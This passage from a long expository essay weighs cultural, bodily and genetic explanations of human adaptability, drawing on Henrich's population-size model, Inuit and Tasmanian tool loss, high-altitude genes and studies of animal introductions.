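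Less obviously, varied mistakes help. A larger β means that learners differ more, so the best of them is further ahead. If everyone made the same mistake, the next generation would have no lucky improvement to copy.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that everyone can identify the best practitioner and learn from her, and that α and β stay the same however good the group becomes. N is the number of people who learn a skill from one another, not the census population, and it may exceed the size of a camp if neighbouring camps mix. Henrich replaced the Gumbel curve with a different one and found the same general pattern.

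He also considered people who sometimes copy the best practitioner and otherwise copy their parents. This slows the change but doesn't alter the break-even number. The number stays the same only because the formula includes no average loss from copying a parent, and it is hard to see why a child should copy a parent more faithfully than an expert.

### The Inuit who lost their kayaks

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a clear example of a group that lost technology it needed. Boyd and colleagues report that an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people who knew how to make things. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions, so they could not learn from the old tools either.

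Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found that the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, no bows and arrows and no leisters, the three-pronged fishing spears that other Inuit used. Their snow houses lacked the long entrance tunnel that keeps in heat. They could not hunt caribou and could hunt seals for only part of the year. They caught few of the char that filled the local streams, and their numbers fell.

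In about 1862, a party of Inuit arrived from Baffin Island and showed the Polar Inuit how to make the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and their population grew again. Their new kayaks were broad like those of Baffin Island, not slim like those of West Greenland, which suggests that they learned the design from the visitors rather than recovering their own.

The Polar Inuit remembered kayaks and bows for some forty years after losing them and had good reason to want them, but could not work out how to make them. They were presumably as intelligent as their grandparents, who had these tools, and lived in the same place, but they could make use of less of their environment.

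The Polar Inuit case is better evidence that people depend on inherited technology than it is for Henrich's model. In the model, skill declines over generations because learners copy imperfectly. But the Polar Inuit lost skills because their experts died suddenly, which could happen to any small group that relies on a few experts.

### What happened in Tasmania?

Henrich developed the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few tools. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 tools. Aboriginal people across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net.

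The archaeological record suggests that some of the difference arose because Tasmanians lost technologies they once had. At Rocky Cape, stone tools outnumbered bone tools three to one 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago the ratio was fifteen to one, and the bone tools later disappeared. Fish bones vanished from sites across the island about 3,800 years ago. Early European visitors wrote that the Tasmanians were astonished to see them catch fish and disgusted at the idea of eating it. Stone tools, meanwhile, became somewhat finer, as the model predicts for easier skills.

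Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reply in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these are easy to make by snapping a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. After giving them up, the Tasmanians still wove baskets, built bark canoes and made waterproof shelters, all of which are harder. If a shortage of learners had made the Tasmanians lose difficult skills, they should have lost these first.

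The Tasmanians may never have fished much. Henrich mentions a proposal that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals they had butchered, and answers that it would be just as puzzling if people on a cool island had never taken up fishing. He also suggests that the bone points may have been for making warm clothes, in which case losing the clothes would matter more than losing the points. But Gilligan has argued that people needed fitted clothing less once the Ice Age ended, so they may have stopped making it.

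Henrich's best argument against explanations based on climate compares Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, which is colder but has similar winds, plants and seals. The people there had bows, harpoons, seal nets, sewn canoes and leggings, and made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in contact with larger groups to the north. The Tasmanians' simple toolkit is therefore unlikely to have been just the best response to a cold coast, though one comparison between two places cannot show that the number of learners caused the difference.

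### Do larger groups have better technology?

In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten island societies in Oceania, where the sea makes it fairly clear who belongs to which group. Larger populations had more kinds of tool and more complex ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Mark Collard, one of the main critics of the population-size hypothesis, has also found evidence for it. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), Collard, Ruttle and colleagues report that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits.

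Most studies of hunter-gatherers have not found that population size matters. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, and only the two just described found that it mattered. Of the other six, four found a link only with environmental risk, and a fifth found links with both risk and how often people moved.

In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues object that these studies measured the wrong thing. Most used census figures for small groups that traded, intermarried and exchanged techniques with their neighbours. One study treated nine groups of Shoshone as separate populations, and some Californian groups in the same data shared a shell currency. Henrich and colleagues compare this with counting the kinds of tool in each American city and expecting the larger cities to have more.

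The census figures may also be wrong. Henrich and colleagues compared the main source of population estimates with an older review of the historical evidence, and the two agreed for only one of 15 groups. For the Yokuts of the northern foothills, one estimate is 360 people and the other is 3,900. Errors that large could easily hide a real effect.

This is a good reason to doubt the negative results, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to test on hunter-gatherers. Nobody has measured how many people a forager in nineteenth-century California learned from, so a supporter can always explain a missing correlation by saying the groups were connected. Islands are a fairer test, but ten is a small sample. Larger societies also tend to have specialists, who get better by practising one craft all day. Vaesen and colleagues point out that neither positive study accounted for this.

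Laboratory experiments avoid the problem because the experimenter decides who can learn from whom. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) taught groups of two to sixteen people to make a simple tool and a complex one in a computer game. The complex tool earned more, but the small groups were much more likely to lose it and fall back on the simple one.

But a learner can also have too much to copy. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four earlier people. Those who saw more planes had better ones available to copy. Yet the planes flew farther over the generations only when each learner saw one person's work, and even then they improved no more than when people practised alone. The researchers suspect that the extra planes overloaded people's memory. The groups in these experiments were all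 far smaller than a real population, so the results show that Henrich's mechanism can work or fail, but not how strongly it has affected human history.

### Would people really copy the best?

Vaesen and colleagues also criticize the model. Many studies of small societies find that children learn mainly from their parents. In simulations, the link between group size and skill disappears if people learn only from their parents, or if they copy whatever is most common. Henrich and colleagues answer that people typically learn first from a parent and later from someone more skilled. Among the Aka of central Africa, most people say that a parent taught them, but boys also learn to hunt from great elephant hunters.

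Adrian Bell measured this directly in Tonga, among women learning a weaving technique that was new to them. Their skill followed a Gumbel distribution, as Henrich had assumed. Bell estimated α and β from the results and found that the group could plausibly lose skill if its teachers were not good enough. Tongans had lost this technique after European contact, and they began to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen.

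The critics also doubt that a group in decline must give up its difficult tools. Suppose an epidemic leaves a village worse at net fishing, so that it catches 90 fish a day instead of 100. The villagers might practise more, trade for food or accept the smaller catch, since there are fewer people to feed. Henrich and colleagues reply that some tools fail completely if one part goes wrong. An archer who no longer knows how to make a bowstring has no working bow, so his knowledge of arrows is useless.

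Both sides are probably right about different tools. Nets can deteriorate gradually, but a kayak either floats or doesn't. The more an environment requires all-or-nothing equipment like kayaks, the more dangerous it is for a small group to live there alone.

### Antarctica and space

Roughly a thousand people spend each winter in Antarctica. The winter temperature at the South Pole averages about −60 °C, yet people in the American station there live in heated rooms and eat cooked meals. In one sense, humans have used technology to reach the last continent.

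But the station's fuel, machinery and nearly all its food come from elsewhere. In 1999 its only doctor, Jerri Nielsen, found a lump in her breast during the winter, when planes could not normally land. Colleagues with no medical training helped her take a sample, and a military aircraft dropped drugs for her treatment. Another plane evacuated her in October. Her colleagues improvised well, but she also depended on the pharmaceutical industry that made the drugs and the air force that delivered them.

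Crewed spaceflight depends even more on supply. Crews have lived on the International Space Station since November 2000. Its equipment recovers about 98% of their water, including sweat and urine, but their food comes from Earth. Three cargo ships failed to reach the station between October 2014 and June 2015, and the astronauts lived on reserves until others arrived. Surviving in orbit with this support may not count as adapting to space, since astronauts have also grown and eaten lettuce there, and hardly anyone would say that lettuce has adapted to space.

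A population has adapted to a place in a stronger sense if it can feed itself, raise children and replace its equipment there. The Netsilik met this standard on King William Island for centuries. No Antarctic station meets it, although a few children have been born at Argentine and Chilean bases. Self-sufficiency is a matter of degree, since London could not feed itself either. But London could get food from farms in the same climate, while everything that keeps an astronaut alive was made on Earth, where people could already live.

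### Who gets the credit?

Most people could not make the tools they use, but Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, think that attributing human adaptability to the intelligence of inventors gives inventors too much credit. Most inventions combine existing ideas, and several people often arrive at the same one independently, as happened with calculus and the telephone. Henrich and Muthukrishna take these independent inventions as a sign that the necessary ideas were already circulating and that no single genius was essential.

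They also cite a study of American patents by Winkler and colleagues, who used surnames as a rough guide to family background. People with the same surname produced more patents when they lived in more diverse counties. An inventor's output therefore seems to depend partly on who else lives nearby.

When several people independently invent the same thing, no particular inventor was indispensable, but intelligence may still have been. Newton and Leibniz, who both invented calculus, were more intelligent than average. Even when an idea is already circulating, someone has to be able to see what it could be combined with.

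In Henrich's model, intelligence and group size can partly replace each other. If people became better at working out what an expert is doing, α would fall. Lowering α/β from 7 to 6 reduces the number of learners a group needs from 616 to 227, so cleverer learners could maintain the same technology with about a third as many people. But patient teaching or written instructions would also lower α, without making anyone more intelligent.

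A single agent, however clever, has nobody else to copy. With one learner (N = 1), ln N is zero, and skill falls in every generation unless copying is almost perfect. But skill is lost this way only because people die and their successors have to learn everything again. An agent that lived for thousands of years and forgot nothing would not need to pass its skills on, so it might depend on a large group much less than humans do.

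## What do the human body, life history and genes contribute?

Building a kayak takes hands as well as knowledge. The human body also affects what people can eat, how much heat they can bear and how many years they can spend learning before they have to feed themselves. All humans share most of these traits, so the traits could help explain why the species lives in so many places. Other traits are more common in some populations than in others, and could help explain how people manage in a particular place, such as Tibet.

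### Hands, sweat and food

The human thumb is long enough, compared with the fingers, to press firmly against the fingertips. This precision grip lets a person push a fine bone needle through a hide. According to *Embodied niche construction in the hominin lineage*, changes in the hand and thumb already supported this grip in early *Homo*. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old, older than any known *Homo* fossil, so the first toolmakers probably managed without a fully human hand. But finer work depends more on the hand. Even if a chimpanzee fully understood the waterproof stitches in an Inuit boot, its short thumb would make them hard to sew.

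Sweating helps people live in hot climates. Each litre of sweat that evaporates from the skin removes about 2,400 kilojoules of heat, and a person can produce more than a litre an hour, roughly enough to remove the heat generated by a steady run. Most furry mammals rely more on panting, which they cannot easily do at a gallop. Some hunters have therefore chased antelope through the hottest part of the day until the animals overheated. In 2024 Eugène Morin and Bruce Winterhalder published a survey of nearly 400 accounts of people hunting by endurance running, from many parts of the world. The accounts show that people can hunt this way, but not how common it was when the human body was evolving. Endurance hunting also requires a lot of water, and the intelligence to track an animal that is often out of sight.

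Humans eat a varied diet, but they have a short gut and cannot live on grass or leaves. They need rich food, or techniques such as cooking and fermentation that make food richer. Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995 that evolving a shorter gut freed the energy our ancestors needed for a large brain, since both organs use a lot of energy. This proposal is uncertain, because a later comparison of 100 mammal species found no general trade-off between brain size and gut size.

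People can't live on lean meat alone. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, note that people can get only about 35% of their calories from protein, because the body can't dispose of the nitrogen that more protein would produce. Small animals have very little fat, so a forager who eats only small game can starve even with plenty of it. The Inuit could live almost entirely on animals partly because seals have a lot of fat.

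### A dolphin with a human mind

*The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, an online essay about why we see no sign of other civilisations in the universe, treats the step from dolphin to human intelligence as separate from the step from human intelligence to technology. A reader replied that dolphins could not build complex tools even with human intelligence, because they have no limb for fine manipulation.

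Real dolphins handle objects with their mouths, snouts and fins. In Shark Bay, Western Australia, some carry sponges to protect their snouts while they probe the seabed. In *The Ecological Conditions That Favor Tool Use and Innovation*, Patterson and Mann (2011) probed with sponges themselves to find out what the dolphins were after. They disturbed fish that burrow under rubble and have no swim bladder, which makes them hard to detect by echo. Sponge carrying was then the only known tool use by wild whales or dolphins, but researchers have since reported a few other cases, including killer whales that break off lengths of kelp and rub each other with them.

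A dolphin with a human mind could plan hunts, teach its young and remember where fish gather in each season, but without hands it could not knot a net or sharpen a spear. With hands, it could do both and perhaps build stone fish traps, but it still could not light a fire under water, so it could not cook, bake clay or smelt metal. People use fire easily because they live on land, among dry wood, an advantage that did not come from their intelligence.

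A clever enough dolphin might find a way round these limits by breeding other sea animals to do some of the work, or by getting humans to do it. At Laguna in southern Brazil, wild dolphins already drive mullet towards fishermen, who throw their nets when the dolphins dive in a certain way. A dolphin that could bargain might gain much more from this arrangement. Similarly, a paralysed person can design a house for others to build. An intelligent agent can therefore sometimes manage without a suitable body of its own, as long as it has some other way to act on what it knows.

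Octopuses have eight dexterous arms and solve puzzles well, but most species live only a year or two, and the mother usually dies at about the time her eggs hatch. The young therefore have little time to learn and usually no parent to learn from.

### Time to learn

In biology, "life history" means the timing of growth, reproduction and death. In 2000, Hillard Kaplan and colleagues described four unusual features of the human life history. People live a long time, children depend on adults for many years, older people past reproductive age help support the young, and men provide much of the food for women and children.

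These features give people time to become skilled. Among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, hunters' output peaks some years after men are at their strongest, so physical growth alone doesn't explain the late peak. Other people have to feed the young until they can feed themselves.

A slow childhood is dangerous for most mammals. Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik argue that each species has a "grey ceiling", a brain size above which mothers would reproduce too slowly to sustain the population. Human mothers get a lot of help, while other great apes get little from fathers or other females. The shortest usual gap between human births is nearly half that of other apes, even though human children take longer to grow up.

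Researchers disagree about who helped most to feed children. Kristen Hawkes and colleagues emphasised grandmothers, because older Hadza women in Tanzania dig up large amounts of starchy tubers. In Kaplan's figures for the Ache and for the Hiwi of Venezuela, grandmothers produce much less surplus food than men. Richerson and Boyd suggest that grandmothers may have been more important earlier, when children had smaller brains and needed less food.

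Long childhoods support culture, because children who don't have to feed themselves can spend years watching, copying and practising. They also meet many possible teachers. Richerson and Boyd cite an estimate that a Hadza or Ache man watches about 300 other men make tools in his lifetime, while a male chimpanzee interacts with only about 20 other males. In Henrich's model of skill and group size, having more people to learn from makes it easier for a population to keep difficult techniques.

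But culture also makes the long childhood possible. Adults produce enough spare food because they have inherited weapons, digging tools and ways of cooking, and they share it according to inherited customs of marriage and kinship. Without these, parents could not feed several slow-growing children at once. So causation probably ran both ways. Better tools helped adults feed children for longer, which gave the children time to master more complicated tools.

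It is hard to say what started this. Richerson and Boyd mention one suggestion, that early hominins in dry country began to share childcare because nursing mothers lose water and could forage farther from a waterhole if someone else minded the baby. There are too few fossils to test the order of events. Richerson and Boyd also accept that these life-history traits could have evolved to support individual reasoning, so we can't use the traits to decide between the cognitive niche and the cultural niche. On either view, a human who had to fend for herself at age five would get little benefit from her large brain.

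### Thin air

Some environments have strained the body in ways that people at the time could not overcome by reasoning. At high altitude, the body gets less oxygen. In La Paz, Bolivia, at nearly 4,000 metres, the oxygen pressure in a resident's arteries is about 60 millimetres of mercury, compared with 100 at sea level.

People from the lowlands adjust to high altitude partly by making more haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. This helps up to a point, but too many red cells make the blood thick and hard to pump. Tibetans' haemoglobin rises much less. *Introgressive Hybridization and Hypoxia Adaptation in High-Altitude Vertebrates* reports that their average level above 4,000 metres is only slightly higher than normal values at sea level.

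Many Tibetans carry a version of the gene *EPAS1* that is associated with this weaker reaction. The gene helps control the body's response to low oxygen. *Evolutionary history of Tibetans inferred from whole-genome sequencing* examined the genomes of 27 Tibetans and ranked *EPAS1* among the top two candidates for natural selection. The ancestors of Tibetans acquired their version by interbreeding with Denisovans or a closely related population, whose relatives had lived on the plateau long before them.

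How the gene helps is less clear. *Detecting past and ongoing natural selection among ethnically Tibetan women* used data from more than 1,000 highlanders in Nepal and confirmed that women with lower haemoglobin had better reproductive outcomes. Apart from *EPAS1*, however, it found no clear sign of selection for lower haemoglobin, so low haemoglobin may accompany some other advantage without causing it. But according to *Human dispersal into East Eurasia*, a 2024 study by Ye and colleagues found that women with middling haemoglobin levels had the most reproductive success, as did women whose haemoglobin carried a full load of oxygen.

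Altitude is most dangerous before and just after birth. Low oxygen slows a baby's growth in the last three months of pregnancy, and small babies are more likely to die. *High-Altitude Adaptation* reports that birthweight falls with altitude in every human population studied. The fall is about half as large for babies of Andean or Tibetan women as for babies of European or Han Chinese women. In the Andes, babies whose parents have more indigenous ancestry are heavier at the same altitude, which points to a genetic cause.

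Spanish settlers in the Andes seem to have had this problem. Chronicles from the conquest record that babies with a Spanish father and an indigenous mother survived better in the mountains. The friar Antonio de la Calancha wrote in the 1630s that no child of Spanish parents survived in the mining town of Potosí until 53 years after its founding. His figure is not a reliable measure of infant deaths, because he was telling the story of a child saved by a saint and because few Spanish women lived in the town at first. Chroniclers also wrote that Spanish women went down to the valleys to give birth. If so, the settlers had found a good solution without knowing anything about oxygen, but it did not let them raise newborns in Potosí.

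### When is a trait necessary?

A trait may help people survive in a place without being necessary for a population to last there. Suppose women in a highland town have six children each, half of them girls, and half the girls grow up to have children of their own. Each woman then leaves 1.5 such daughters, and the town grows. If thin air kills a fifth of the children who would otherwise have survived, she leaves 1.2, and the town still grows. If it kills two-fifths of them, she leaves 0.9, and the town dies out unless newcomers keep arriving. A gene that prevented these deaths would help in both cases, but the town would depend on it for survival only in the second.

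The genes probably helped the first settlers in the Andes but weren't necessary. *Neonatal Variables, Altitude of Residence and Aymara Ancestry in Northern Chile* estimates that people have lived in the highlands for only 400 to 500 generations. It argues that this is too short for new mutations to have arisen and spread widely, so natural selection more likely acted on variants that some settlers already had. Those variants could become common only if the population survived while they were still rare. However, the first settlers may have moved up gradually or spent part of each year lower down.

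People without highland ancestry can live at high altitude today. Leadville, Colorado, a mining town at about 3,100 metres, has had residents of mostly lowland ancestry since the 1870s. But modern hospitals can save many small babies, and newcomers can sustain a town even if its residents would not replace themselves through births.

### Fever on the West African coast

Disease was a more severe limit. In *Statistical Reports on the Sickness, Mortality, and Invaliding among the Troops* (1840), Major Tulloch analysed the records of British Army soldiers stationed in West Africa in the early nineteenth century. Over 18 years, disease killed an average of 483 of every 1,000 white soldiers in the Sierra Leone command each year. The command included an especially deadly station on the Gambia, and the figure for Sierra Leone alone was probably no more than 350. The rate among Black soldiers was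 about 30 per 1,000. About 18 of every 1,000 British infantry at home died each year, according to *The Geographical Distribution of Health and Disease*.

The average overstates the usual danger because it includes 1825 and 1826. Without the worst years, about 17% of the white troops died annually. Many had chosen service in Africa instead of a punishment, and they drank heavily, ate salted food and lived in wretched huts. But sober people died too. In 1825 the army sent 103 volunteers of good character to an island where they could not buy alcohol. After 18 months, 62 were dead and 21 had gone home as invalids. Of 89 missionaries who came to the coast between 1804 and 1825, 54 died.

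A natural experiment took place in the Gambia in 1825. In May, 108 men landed, and by 21 September, 87 of them had died. Another 91 stayed on a ship offshore because the barracks had no room, and none died there. When they moved into the barracks, the combined force was 112 men, and 73 of those died within three months. A detachment of 40 to 50 Black soldiers lost one man over the same period.

The doctors suspected that bad air from swamps caused the outbreaks, so the colonists cleared mangroves and the army built barracks on a hill 400 feet high. Neither measure reliably helped. Medical officers compared the outbreaks with rainfall, temperature, air pressure and wind, but found exceptions to every pattern. They reasoned sensibly from careful records, but they didn't know that mosquitoes carry malaria and yellow fever, the two diseases most likely responsible.

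The Black soldiers' lower death rate could be due to immunity from earlier infections rather than to their genes. People who survive malaria repeatedly in childhood become partly immune, and one attack of yellow fever usually protects for life. Many of these soldiers came from slave ships that the British navy had captured off the coast, so they had probably been exposed to both diseases before. Black Americans who settled in Liberia had African ancestors but had grown up elsewhere, and many of them died. According to the historian Tom Shick, 4,571 settlers arrived between 1820 and 1843, and only 1,819 of them were alive there in 1843. This suggests that growing up among the diseases mattered a great deal.

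The best-known example of inherited protection is the sickle-cell variant of a haemoglobin gene. A child who inherits one copy is about 90% less likely to get severe malaria, but a child with two copies has sickle-cell disease, which usually kills early without treatment. If one in ten copies of the gene in a population is the sickle variant, about 18% of children inherit one copy and 1% inherit two. Where malaria is common, the benefit to the 18% is large enough to keep the variant in the population despite the early deaths among the 1%.

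Medicine later gave newcomers much of the protection that local people had from immunity. Chemists isolated quinine in 1820, but doctors took decades to learn to give people enough of it before they fell ill. In 1854 William Baikie took a steamship up the Niger and gave his twelve European crew members quinine daily, and none of them died. Scientists showed around 1900 that mosquitoes carry malaria and yellow fever, and a yellow fever vaccine followed in the 1930s. Progress was uneven, and *Malaria's contribution to World War One* describes how British and German commanders in East Africa relied mostly on African and Indian soldiers, who caught malaria less often, but exempted them from the general order to take quinine.

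People eventually solved the problem by reasoning, but only after centuries of deaths, and the solution required microscopes, chemistry and the work of many people. A clever soldier who landed in the Gambia in 1825 could do little to protect himself except leave.

### How much did local genes matter?

In 2011, Boyd and colleagues gave local genetic change only a small part in the spread of humans, but geneticists knew of much less such change then than they do now. In 2014, they traced the Tibetan *EPAS1* variant to Denisovans. A 2015 study reported strong selection on genes that process fats in the Greenland Inuit, probably because of the Inuit diet of sea animals. The Bajau, who dive for food in Southeast Asia, have unusually large spleens, which store oxygen-rich blood, and a 2018 study linked their spleen size to a gene variant. In 2024, a preprint by Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues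 identified 347 places in the genome where selection had probably acted on people in Europe and western Asia during the past 14,000 years.

These discoveries make it hard to claim that human evolution nearly stopped once culture took over. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about how humans spread, because most of the selection that Akbari's team detected happened in regions where people already lived, and much of it may reflect farming, crowding and new diseases. Natural selection also can't favour a gene for digesting Arctic food until people are eating that food, and they need boats or harpoons to get it.

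Amundsen's men had no Inuit ancestry, but they survived both winters in Netsilik clothing. The Polar Inuit's numbers fell when they lost their kayaks, although their genes presumably stayed the same. Equipment therefore seems to have made more difference in the Arctic than local genes. But Amundsen's men did not raise children there, so their voyage does not show how much the genes helped over many generations.

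The claim is weakest for high plateaus and malarial lowlands, where the danger was mainly to babies and young children and no early technology removed it. People may have been able to visit or thinly settle such places without special genes, but their populations probably could not have grown as large.

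## Do animals with larger brains do better in new environments?

People have moved animals around the world for centuries, for hunting, farming, pets or pest control, and often by accident. Some of these animals founded lasting populations, which biologists call establishment success, and others died out. These introductions are better evidence than the human record about whether intelligence helps in an unfamiliar place, because there have been hundreds of them, involving many species, and the records include failures.

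Other factors also affect whether an introduction succeeds. A hundred deer are more likely to found a herd than two, and some regions are easier to settle than others. Ancestry matters too, because thirty successful introductions of red deer are evidence about only one species, and sika deer may succeed because of traits that both species inherited from a common ancestor. Biologists can use statistical models to adjust for all of these factors if someone recorded the details.

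Most of these studies use relative brain size as a stand-in for intelligence, because nobody has given intelligence tests to hundreds of species. Larger animals generally have larger brains, so researchers estimate the brain weight expected for each species' body weight and measure how far its actual brain weight is above or below that. A squirrel's brain, for example, is much smaller than a cow's but large for its body size.

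### From a large brain to a lasting population

According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, large brains evolved because flexible behaviour protects animals against environmental change. A larger brain is supposed to make an animal better at learning and at inventing new behaviour, which helps it find unfamiliar food and avoid unfamiliar predators. Such an animal should be more likely to survive, and a population of them more likely to last.

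*Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* (Sol, Bacher and colleagues, 2008) explains how flexible behaviour could save a newly released population. If the animals cannot find enough to eat, deaths will outnumber births and the population will shrink until it disappears. Learning to eat something new could reverse the decline. Even a population that would normally grow can die out through bad luck while it is small. Suppose someone releases four birds, and each has a 60% chance of dying before it can breed. If their deaths are independent, there is a 13% chance that all four die. If flexible behaviour cuts each bird's risk to 40%, that chance falls to under 3%.

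The hypothesis is that large brains help animals survive in new places and that natural selection enlarged them for that reason. Species introductions can test the first part but not the second.

### Birds, mammals, amphibians and reptiles

In *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments* (2005), Daniel Sol, Richard Duncan and colleagues examined 645 introductions of 195 bird species worldwide and found that birds with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. An earlier study of birds released in New Zealand found the same pattern.

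In their 2008 study of mammals, Sol and colleagues counted an introduction as successful if it produced a lasting population on an island or in a mainland state outside the species' native range. They excluded introductions that were less than 20 years old, had an uncertain outcome, or involved an unknown number of released animals. This left about 440 introductions of 66 species with known brain sizes. About 77% of these introductions succeeded, but the true rate may be lower because it is easy to miss cases where a few animals escape and soon die.

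Species with large brains for their body size did better, but absolute brain mass made no detectable difference. The evidence was weaker when the researchers removed both the species introduced only once and the deer genus *Cervus*, which people had introduced most often. In that smaller sample, a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 4 or 5 times in 100 if brain size did not matter. The association was stronger after the researchers accounted for the number of animals released and the range of habitats each species uses, although the number released was a better predictor than brain size.

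The estimated effect is modest. For a species with a 77% chance of success, an increase of 0.2 in relative brain size on the study's logarithmic scale would raise that chance to about 83%. This increase means a brain 22% heavier if the logarithms are natural, or 58% heavier if they are base 10.

Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011), in *Smart Moves*, ran a similar test on 561 introductions of 72 species of amphibians and reptiles. They adjusted for ancestry and for the number of separate attempts to introduce animals to each place, and estimated the effect of brain size separately for seven regions. In the table, a positive slope means that species with relatively large brains did better.

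| Region | Slope | Could the true slope be zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 3.3 | Yes, with only two recorded failures |
| Central and South America | 3.0 | No |
| South and Southeast Asia | 2.6 | Yes, with only one recorded failure |
| Pacific islands | 1.36 | Yes |
| North America | 0.65 | No |
| Europe, North Africa and northern Asia | 0.28 | No |
| Australasia | −1.4 | No |

The slope is positive in six regions, but two of the three steepest slopes are based on a total of three failures. In Australasia, species with relatively small brains did better. Amiel and colleagues suggest that food is scarcer there, so the energy a large brain uses is harder to replace. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and nobody would have counted a positive slope there against the cognitive buffer hypothesis.

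The pattern also appears in frogs and lizards, which makes it more general but makes it less clear that intelligence is responsible. Researchers usually attribute flexible behaviour in birds and mammals to the forebrain. Amphibians and reptiles have smaller forebrains, without structures directly equivalent to those in birds and mammals. Amiel and colleagues therefore think that larger brains may have helped these animals by sharpening their senses or improving their control of movement, and that their data cannot distinguish this from better learning.

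### Is innovation the link?

Sol, Duncan and colleagues tried to test the middle of the causal chain. Louis Lefebvre, one of the team, had been collecting reports in bird journals of birds eating new foods or getting food in new ways. In one report from the war in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, vultures waited beside minefields for gazelles to set off the mines. Ornithologists study some species much more than others, so the researchers adjusted the number of reports for each species to account for this.

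Bird species with larger brains innovated more, and species that innovated more were more likely to establish themselves. When the team compared possible explanations for these links, the data favoured the one in which large brains help birds by making them more innovative, rather than through some trait unrelated to cognition.

This is the most direct evidence in the introduction studies that behaviour matters, but adjusting for research effort may not remove every bias in the reports. People are more likely to see a garden bird open a milk bottle than a forest bird do something equally clever. Garden birds are also used to living near people, which helps if they are released near a town or farm. They could therefore have more recorded innovations and more success abroad without being more intelligent.

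Innovation does not always require much intelligence. A bold or very hungry bird may try a new food that a cleverer but more cautious one ignores.

### Comparing invaders with their relatives

Studies of closely related species avoid some of the problems of comparing distantly related ones, such as pigeons and crows. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* (Dickinson, Young and colleagues, 2023) examined parrots reported in the wild in the mainland United States, nearly all of them escaped or released pets. Of 73 species, 25 had established breeding populations. Species with larger brains for their body size were no more likely to have established them. Only the time since a species was first seen in the wild predicted whether it was breeding.

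This is a weak test, and Dickinson and colleagues themselves call their model cursory. They did not know how many birds of each species had escaped, and they did not account for local temperature. Nine of the 25 breeding species had no brain measurement. Parrots as a group also have unusually large brains. If nearly all of them are flexible enough to live in Florida, differences in brain size between them may not matter much, even if a typical parrot has an advantage over a typical pigeon.

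Other researchers have tested learning directly. Two small Australian lizards, *Lampropholis delicata* and *Lampropholis guichenoti*, live together in suburban Sydney and eat mostly the same insects. Inspectors have found both in goods arriving in New Zealand, but only *L. delicata* has established populations overseas. Bezzina, Amiel and Shine put 16 lizards of each species in a Y-shaped maze once a day for 15 days, with a cricket always at the end of the same arm (*Does Invasion Success Reflect Superior Cognitive Ability?*, 2014).

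Both species reached the cricket faster as the days went by, but only because they spent less time sitting still. Neither became more likely to turn the right way. The invader, *L. delicata*, was consistently slower than the stay-at-home species because it froze for longer. Bezzina and colleagues therefore found no sign that the invader was more intelligent, but they also had no evidence that either species had learned where the food was. Hiding may have helped *L. delicata* more than intelligence did, since a lizard that keeps still in a crate is more likely to reach another country.

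Few other studies compare invaders with relatives or competitors that have not spread. In *Can Cognitive Ability Give Invasive Species the Means to Succeed?* (2020), Szabo, Damas-Moreira and Whiting searched several databases and found only 17 comparisons between species, including those based on brain size. Some favour the invaders. Invasive green crabs were faster than native blue crabs to learn where a mussel was buried. In another experiment, researchers taught crayfish to treat the smell of goldfish as a sign of danger by pairing it with chemicals from a crushed crayfish. After a long exposure, the invasive red swamp crayfish still reacted to the smell three weeks later, while a native Italian species had stopped after two.

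These animals differ in other ways too. Green crabs tolerate a wide range of temperatures and salt levels and reproduce quickly. European fruit flies that had settled in Chile were no better at learning where to lay their eggs than flies from their native range, but they laid more eggs. Szabo and colleagues point out that researchers usually test invaders after they have established themselves. They suggest testing animals before releasing them on small islands, then recording how they do, to find out whether intelligence helped.

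The great-tailed grackle, a blackbird, has spread without people introducing it to new areas. In the late nineteenth century, its US range barely extended beyond southern Texas, and it now breeds across much of the west. Corina Logan and colleagues gave some grackles repeated practice at reversal learning, in which food hidden in a tube of one colour is later moved to a tube of another. The birds became faster at switching, and afterwards they did better on puzzle boxes that could be opened in several ways. Flexibility in this species can therefore improve with practice and carry over to a different task.

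Flexibility did not explain where the grackles had spread, however. Logan's team compared birds from Tempe, Arizona, an older population in the middle of the expansion, with birds from Woodland, California, near its northern edge. On average, the Woodland birds were no more flexible, innovative or willing to explore than the Tempe birds. They were more persistent, taking part in a larger share of the trials, and individuals varied more in how innovative they were. All grackles may be flexible enough to move north, and persistence may matter more in determining which ones do. But with only two populations, the study cannot separate the effects of living at the range edge from other differences between Tempe and Woodland.

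### Is city life difficult?

Cities are also new environments, and many animals have moved into them without help. In *Inter-Individual Variability in Fear of Humans and Relative Brain Size* (2011), Martina Carrete and José Tella compared 42 bird species in and around a recently built South American city. The species differed in how far they had moved into the city. Carrete and Tella measured how close a car could get to a bird before it fled.

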